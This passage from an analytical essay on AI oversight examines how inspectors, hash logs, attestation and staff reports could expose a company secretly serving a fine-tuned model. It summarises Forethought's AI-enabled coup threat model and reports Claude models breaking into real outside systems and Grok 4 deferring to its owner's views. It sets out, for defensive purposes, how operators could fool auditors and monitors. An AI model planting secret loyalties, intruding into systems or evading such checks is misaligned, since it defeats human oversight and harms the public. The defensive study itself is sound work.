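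When that review came out, METR had nearly finished a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, including figures on the computing used for training. METR published the results a week after the work ended.

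The private evidence again differed from the public account. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private report gave a best estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold, although the risk of catastrophe was still low.

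Preparing evidence for an inspector can also reveal gaps in a company's own checks. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

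None of these reviews was designed to find secret fine-tuning. The October review assessed a written report, and the larger study measured the pace of research. Anthropic's report addresses deliberately planted misalignment, but the public version, *Risk Report* (2026), has less than one page on the subject in a section of more than 60 pages, according to its contents list. The work at OpenAI comes closer because METR can sample checkpoints there. But those checkpoints come from one very large training run, and a fine-tune like the engineer's would be a separate small job.

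For a review in 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. Such evidence can show how a company understands its own risks, but a rogue engineer's colleagues could answer every question honestly without knowing about her model. An inspector looking for that model would need the job register, the chip records and the hashes from the servers. METR's team at Anthropic might be able to get some of these, though its published reviews do not describe such a search.

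### Confidentiality, privacy and security

Companies object to inspection mainly because it could reveal valuable secrets. Anthropic lists information about computing and training among the things it cannot share publicly, and an auditor would need that information to compare jobs with chip use. Inspectors with inside access are meant to solve this problem by examining the evidence privately and publishing their conclusions.

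The public then has to trust the inspectors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. On 4 December the company refused to give a committee of British MPs the full report. White (2026) accepted on Anthropic's behalf, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. His request seems reasonable, because a second reader could check METR's reasoning without giving the evidence to Anthropic's rivals.

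Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies do not make standard claims about risk that anyone can clearly confirm or refute. This is a good objection to treating METR's judgments as an audit. It applies much less to audit hooks, because a claim that a server is running the approved weights is specific enough to check, and the auditor can publish the result without revealing anything about the model's design.

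Hooks also differ in how much they reveal about users. A hash request involves no customer data, whereas logs may contain private conversations. A replay service can avoid most of this privacy problem by accepting only conversations that the customer chooses to submit. The training register needs more care, since fine-tuning data might include a hospital's discharge letters. The register could hold a hash of the data, and an inspector would read the examples only when there is a reason.

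Any hook could also help an intruder. A channel that lets checkpoints leave the company could leak the whole model, while a hash request returns only 32 bytes. Even if an intruder could replace each hash with 32 bytes of the weights, stealing a 140-gigabyte model would take more than four billion requests.

Attackers also target inspectors. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. Keeping inspectors' work on the AI company's machines reduces this risk but lets the company watch what they look at.

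### How independent the inspectors are

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, it is too close to the company, and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many people in that position.

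The concern about METR's closeness to Anthropic is fair, but METR's conduct is some evidence against the worst interpretation. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the larger study, although it used free tokens for the analysis. In August it reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, so it should be able to survive losing any one company's cooperation. It also criticised Anthropic's monitoring while the company still had the right to block the review.

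OpenAI's assessors also have ties to the company they assess. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI must approve the people it sends. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. Using several inspectors with different funders would reduce the chance that they all overlook the same thing. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests also help with independence, because a second inspector can run them and compare the results.

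The strongest argument in Gyges is about authority. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station at the largest banks, but bank examiners have legal powers, and a bank cannot end an inspection by withdrawing their access.

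## When the operator is the one misusing the system

Inspectors offer weak protection against a company's own leaders if the company can end an inspection whenever it likes. Most of the other checks have the same weakness. The coding-assistant engineer had to hide her fine-tune from her employer's security staff, release manager and logs. If the chief executive had ordered the fine-tune, the people running those checks would have answered to the person who gave the order.

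### What the operator controls

An operator has four advantages that the engineer lacked. First, the operator controls what gets logged, so an executive who wants to hide a training job can run it on machines that aren't logged.

The operator can also see which account a request comes from and send a few chosen customers to a different model. The engineer needed a trigger because her model answered everyone, but this separate model doesn't need one. An examiner with access to that model might well notice the problem quickly, but everyone outside the chosen group can test the service for years without reaching it.

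Because every request passes through its servers, the operator may be able to recognise an auditor's questions and answer them with the declared model. It also holds the signing keys. A valid signature shows that the operator approved a model, so checking signatures won't expose a modified model that the operator has signed. The operator often owns the hardware too, which gives it the physical access that researchers have used to forge attestations.

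*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the underlying problem as one of naming. A security claim about a hosted model relies on an identifier, such as the model's name, but the name does not determine which weights and settings the operator serves. The engineer had to pass off her version as the approved one, whereas her employer could decide that the name covers both versions.

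### A standard the company cannot rewrite

If the operator authorised the change, checking the system against the operator's own list of approved versions will not reveal a problem. A secret change would still breach integrity as Banerjee and Aarne define it, but companies keep many harmless changes secret, such as adjustments to a spam filter. To call a change misuse, an outsider needs a standard that the company's leaders cannot secretly alter.

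A law, a contract or a public promise can supply a standard for judging the operator, provided the wording is specific enough to test. For example, a company could promise that every customer on a plan gets answers from the weights whose hash is in the public log. An executive who secretly served another model would break that promise, no matter who approved the change. A promise that an assistant is politically neutral leaves much more room for dispute. If Anthropic had promised to tell customers about every weakened answer, there would have been much less to debate about its hidden limits on Claude Fable 5. A company can withdraw a public promise more easily than it can escape a contract, but customers can see the withdrawal.

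### AI-enabled coups

The most serious concern about operators is that a few people could use AI to take over a country. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that this could happen even in an established democracy. The people most likely to attempt this are leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials.

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders or warn others. Forethought argues that AI could remove this limit on power. Its first premise is that AI will surpass the best human experts in fields that matter for seizing power, including weapons design, hacking and political strategy. The second is that armies, governments and AI companies will replace people with AI. The third is that a small group could then control the AI in one of three ways: the systems might openly obey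 one leader, they might have secret loyalties, or the group might keep the most capable systems to itself. Exclusive access is dangerous even if no army has automated its forces, because the group could secretly design and build its own weapons or use the AI to plan a conventional coup. If an army had automated its forces, the group could also try to hack them.

Secret loyalties could spread from a company to an army in stages. A chief executive could replace engineers with obedient AI systems and tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation would do the same to its successors, and eventually one of them would help to build military systems. The plotters might not need many loyal military systems, because coup plotters often succeed by convincing everyone that they have already won. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, from AXRP, Davidson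 suggests that a tenth of the forces could be enough if the rest were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

Forethought was describing future systems. In April 2025, it thought that planting a secret loyalty in a prominent model would take so much technical work that somebody would notice. In 2026, Banerjee and Aarne also thought that current models lacked the awareness and independence to scheme on someone's behalf.

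The replacement of staff by AI is the part of the argument that has moved fastest. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that the companies had published. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work led by Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, though people still set the overall direction and decide what to release. Automated monitors there flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people read at most about one in a million of all transcripts. These figures weaken the assumption that a secret training job would need many human helpers, but they don't show whether any executive wants a coup or how far armies will automate.

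Forethought's countermeasures fall into three groups:

- **Rules.** AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty or get round a company's security. No single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup.
- **Enforcement.** Different teams should control different stages of development, several people should review all the code, and security should hold even against senior executives. Auditors should get the weights, the training data, the training code and its history of changes.
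- **Shared power.** Companies should tell outsiders what their models can do and who is using how much computing power. Governments should buy military AI from several independent developers, whose systems could also monitor one another.

A leader who wanted power could remove many of these measures. Forethought replies that some of them need another party's consent to remove. For example, a government cannot rewrite the terms of service of a company it buys from. Forethought also argues that many potential plotters are opportunists who would never start without an easy opening. The reply is convincing for contracts and for buying from several developers. It is weaker for a company's internal rules, which Forethought itself says are easier than laws both to establish and to remove.

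### Are plotters easier to catch than accidents?

In July 2025, Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said that nobody had intended this and that it came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, cites a case like this, without naming the model, as one reason to take secret loyalties seriously.

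xAI's explanation is plausible. The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* gives several reasons why a model might become loyal to its maker by accident. Loyalty to one's creator is common in the stories that models learn from, and pleasing the chief executive may happen to earn high scores in training. But the behaviour would look much the same from outside if someone had planted it, so an outsider would need the training records to tell the difference.

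The essay compares planted loyalties with hidden aims that a model picks up in training without anyone intending it. Several of its points suggest that planted loyalties are easier to deal with:

- The plotter has to do something to the training process, and this leaves traces in logs, data and code.
- A plotter has a career and freedom to lose, so the threat of punishment can work.
- There are only so many people a model might plausibly serve, and an auditor can test for each of them.
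- The model may need a way to recognise the person it serves, and an auditor could pretend to be that person.

The point about traces fits the experiments on hidden behaviour, where access to the training data helped auditors most. But the essay assumes that the defenders control the logs, the data and the code. If the plotters run the company, they control all three. The traces would still exist at first, but outsiders would benefit from them only if someone other than the plotters held a copy.

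Punishment is also a weaker threat than it seems. Let *p* be the chance of getting caught, *G* what the plotter would gain by succeeding and *L* what they would lose by failing. A plotter who simply weighs the two is deterred when

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

An executive who wants to tilt an assistant's answers about a rival gains little and could lose a career, so even a modest chance of exposure may be enough to deter them. Someone planning a coup who values control of the country at nine times what they stand to lose would go ahead unless the chance of getting caught was above 90%. If the coup succeeded, the plotters would also control the courts that might have punished them.

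A short list of suspects doesn't always help much. Lamerton and Roger found that their auditors still detected very little when told which politician a model favoured. A long list also produces false alarms. An auditor who tests for loyalty to 1,000 people, with a 1% false positive rate for each, should expect to flag about ten people wrongly. Impersonating the person a model is loyal to fails if the model requires a password that only that person knows.

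Plotters who know how auditors will test a model can also keep changing it until it passes, whereas nobody adjusts an accidental training flaw to evade tests. Davidson therefore wants companies to prevent the teams that shape a model's character from accessing the tests that other teams will use on it. This would hinder a single team but not a chief executive with access to both the model and the tests.

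Plotters' best reason for caution may be that they cannot know what future tests will reveal. Davidson imagines a company that plants a secret loyalty in a model, and then five years later someone invents a better test and runs it on the stored weights. He thinks that until quite late in AI development, such a company might conclude it would probably get caught. A president who openly demands obedient military AI faces less risk of exposure, because there is no secret to discover.

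Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, suggested that companies have another reason for caution, because an AI able to deceive everyone else might also be deceiving the company that built it. Davidson was not convinced, because the company could have private tests that it had never trained the model to pass. He did agree that the worry might make some companies hesitate to put their AI into weapons. But the essay suggests that many of the worst plotters would accept a 90% risk of losing control to the AI for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence.

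On balance, a planted loyalty is easier to catch when someone outside the company holds the records and the old weights. If the company holds everything, the loyalty may well be harder to catch because the plotters can prepare for known tests.

### One scheme and every check

Suppose a company runs an assistant with ten million customers. Four hundred of them work for a parliamentary committee that is drafting rules for AI companies. Three of the company's leaders secretly have a copy of the model fine-tuned to favour weaker rules and serve it only to those 400 accounts, while everyone else still gets the unchanged public version.

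Random checks of the company's answers would probably miss this. If all customers ask equally often, one answer in 25,000 comes from the altered model. Rerunning 10,000 random answers would then have a 33% chance of including at least one from that model, and a 95% chance would require rerunning about 75,000. If the committee's staff choose which answers to check, all of those answers come from the altered model.

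Without a copy of the weights, the staff can also send the same ordinary questions from their own accounts and from accounts with no visible connection to parliament, then test whether the two sets of answers differ. Customer settings and past conversations can change an assistant's answers, so the accounts need the same settings and a clean history. A clear difference would give the committee a good reason to demand an explanation, though it would not prove that the company had changed the weights, since a hidden prompt could have the same effect.

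Rerunning the answers requires the declared weights, which the company may not want to hand over. Researchers working on arms-control-style agreements for AI have studied the same problem, since neither country in a treaty trusts the other's data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that a verifier rerun a random sample of the declared answers, and rerun the training between randomly chosen pairs of consecutive checkpoints. It warns that a dishonest party could submit training code that writes in the expected weights instead of computing them through training, so someone also has to read the code.

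*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes doing the reruns in a data centre that both sides trust. The amount of information that can leave would be limited, and on-site staff would have little outside contact. The paper estimates that developing this would take one to six years. It also says it is unclear how well this would resist cheating, because more than one training history might lead to the same weights.

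Cryptographic checks that need less computation may be enough to detect a simple model swap. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one in which the company commits to its declared weights in advance. The check is very likely to expose a company that runs another model and reports that model's calculations truthfully. It is not guaranteed to catch a company that cheats in another way, such as by inventing the calculations.

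The table applies each mechanism to the committee's case.

| Mechanism | What it would show | How the leaders could defeat it | What outside element would restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident log | A training job and a model that match no approval | Leave both out | Committee software that rejects unlogged models; outside witnesses |
| Attestation | A hash on the committee's server that is not on the public list | Add the altered model to the list, or tamper with hardware they own | An outside body that controls the list; a neutral data centre |
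| Rerunning answers | Answers that the declared weights would not have given | Keep the committee's answers out of the sample | Staff who choose the answers; a trusted site that holds the declared weights |
| Proof of fine-tuning | That a declared job followed its plan | Declare nothing | Software that accepts no model without a proof; outside approval of the data |
| Statistical tests | Different answers for the committee and the public | Recognise testers and give them the public model | Ordinary questions from the committee's own accounts |
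| Examining the model or its data | The slant, perhaps easily, since it needs no trigger | Hand over the public model and its data | A verified hash from the committee's server; training records held elsewhere |
| Text watermark | That the company's model wrote a text, but not which version | No need to | None, because both versions carry the same mark |
| Fingerprints and markers | That both versions come from the same original | No need to | None, for the same reason |
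| Chip records and job register | Training time with no registered job | Alter the records, or hide the job in a larger one | A cloud host's records; repeats of randomly chosen training steps |
| Inspectors | Files and conversations that point to the job | Restrict or end their access | A legal right to stay and ask questions |
| Staff reports | That the job exists, and who ordered it | Tell very few people, or threaten them | A reporting channel outside the company; protection from retaliation |

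### Designing for an operator nobody trusts

Before anyone tests its system, a company should commit to specific model weights, to its prompts, to the settings it may use, and to whether all customers get the same version. For the weights, Forethought recommends hashing them immediately after training and saving the hash in several safe places. The three leaders could not then change the model and claim it had always been that way, although the hash would not expose a slant they had planted during the original training. Auditors should also fix their questions and thresholds in advance, and keep them secret until the test.

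The hashed weights also need to be preserved, because the leaders could otherwise delete them. An independent custodian could store an encrypted copy of every released model, with the key divided among several other organisations. The leaders would then face the risk that Davidson describes, of a new test exposing an old loyalty, for as long as the custodian kept the copies.

People outside the company should hold some of the keys used to approve a release. Requiring signatures from three outside bodies gives the most protection, but any one of them can hold up an urgent repair. If each is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least one will be missing about 3% of the time. Requiring any two of the three cuts the chance of being unable to approve a release to about 0.03%, and the company's leaders still have to deceive or win over two organisations. The keyholders need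 different funders and, ideally, different governments, or the second signature adds little. They also need to know what they are signing, because a body that approves every hash it receives adds delay but no more protection than the company's own list.

The customer's software should refuse to connect to servers it can't verify. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, users can check that an answer came from a model that passed a logged audit. For the committee, parliament's technical staff could install software from an independent supplier that runs this check on every connection and rejects any server that fails. The leaders would then have to log the altered model or lose the 400 accounts. Logging it would create a public entry, and somebody may ask why the company is running two versions at once.

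Tests should look like ordinary use, even though this makes them less efficient. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, studied five methods for checking whether a host has tampered with an image classifier. All five use specially made images whose labels are more likely to change if someone alters the model. Hoque and colleagues proved that this extra sensitivity can give the test away. If tampering changes the label of a test image more often than that of an ordinary one, by a difference of Δ, the best possible detector can tell the two kinds apart with an accuracy of at least

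(1 + Δ) / 2

where 50% is guessing and the accuracy is the average of the detector's success on test images and on ordinary ones. If tampering changes 60% of test labels and 20% of ordinary ones, Δ is 0.4 and the accuracy is at least 70%.

Real detectors did much better than this minimum. When the host knew which method the tester was using, the average AUC was at least 0.989 for all five methods. When the host used the detector to conceal its tampering, every method needed more queries than ordinary images would have. Making the test images harder to recognise also made them less sensitive or harder to produce. The numbers may differ for chatbots, but the lesson probably still applies. The committee's staff should test with the kind of questions they ask every day, from the accounts they normally use, even though they will need more of them.

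### Staff who report

An employee may be the only person outside the plot who can see the altered model. Forethought recommends secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation as a backstop for when other kinds of transparency fail. Suppose that each person who knows about the job has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With *n* people involved, the chance of at least one report is

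1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each person who knows about the misuse independently has a 5% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is 64% for 20 people but only 14% for three. The plotters can keep the number small if AI agents do the work that engineers used to do. Colleagues also influence one another, so a climate of fear could silence all 20 at once.

Public commitments make an employee's report of misuse much more useful. Without them, the company can deny the report, and proving it might mean taking secret files. If the company has committed to a public list of hashes, the employee can give a regulator the hash of the file on the committee's server, along with the machine and the time, without revealing anything about how the model works. If the hash is missing from the list, the regulator can demand an attestation from that machine before the leaders have time to replace the file.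 The regulator needs to confirm the hash independently, because a malicious employee could invent one.

Employees must be able to report misuse to someone outside the company's chain of command. A hotline run by the legal department would send reports about the chief executive to the executive's own subordinates. Inspectors inside the company can help, but only if employees may talk to them without telling a manager first.

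Forethought also wants AI systems to alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. These alerts could replace some of the human witnesses lost to automation, and an agent ordered to plant a secret loyalty in an AI system is in a good position to notice. But the people giving the order may also be able to retrain the agent or disable its alerts. Mistaken alerts could expose confidential work, so a person outside the company would have to review each one before acting on it.

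### The case against heavy measures

These rules would slow companies down. Forethought accepts that many of its security measures could reduce productivity or create legal risk, and warns that burdensome rules are easier for a power-seeking leader to remove. Researchers fine-tune models all the time, and although any of those jobs could in principle produce a model that breaks the rules, requiring outside signatures for every experiment would be impractical. It is more reasonable to log all training automatically and require signatures only before a model reaches customers. Models used inside the company would then need some other check, since Forethought fears that loyalties will first appear in those models.

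Some secrecy is legitimate. A company that has just discovered a way around its safeguards may want to repair the model before disclosing the weakness. Safety researchers build models with secret loyalties to test detection methods, and their training records would look alarming on their own. A commitment can hide a training job's details while fixing its date, so the company could explain the job privately to an auditor and publish more later. But rivals may still learn something about the company's plans from the number and timing of entries.

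The most serious objection is that inspectors would gain power. Whoever controls the list of approved models can block a competitor's release or demand a change in return for a signature, and anyone storing the weights becomes a target for thieves. Giving these powers to a government does not remove the danger of a coup, because Forethought itself counts heads of state among the most likely plotters. A president who controlled the only inspectorate could approve a loyal model and reject the others.

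Forethought would therefore divide oversight among the executive, legislators from all the major parties, the courts and independent auditors. The same division suits the technical jobs. One body could witness the log, another could hold a share of the release key, and a third could store old weights without being able to read them. Dividing the work costs more and takes longer, and the bodies may blame one another when something goes wrong. It would be excessive for most coding assistants, but it is much easier to justify for a model that advises a parliament or controls weapons, where a few people could gain a great deal from a secret change.
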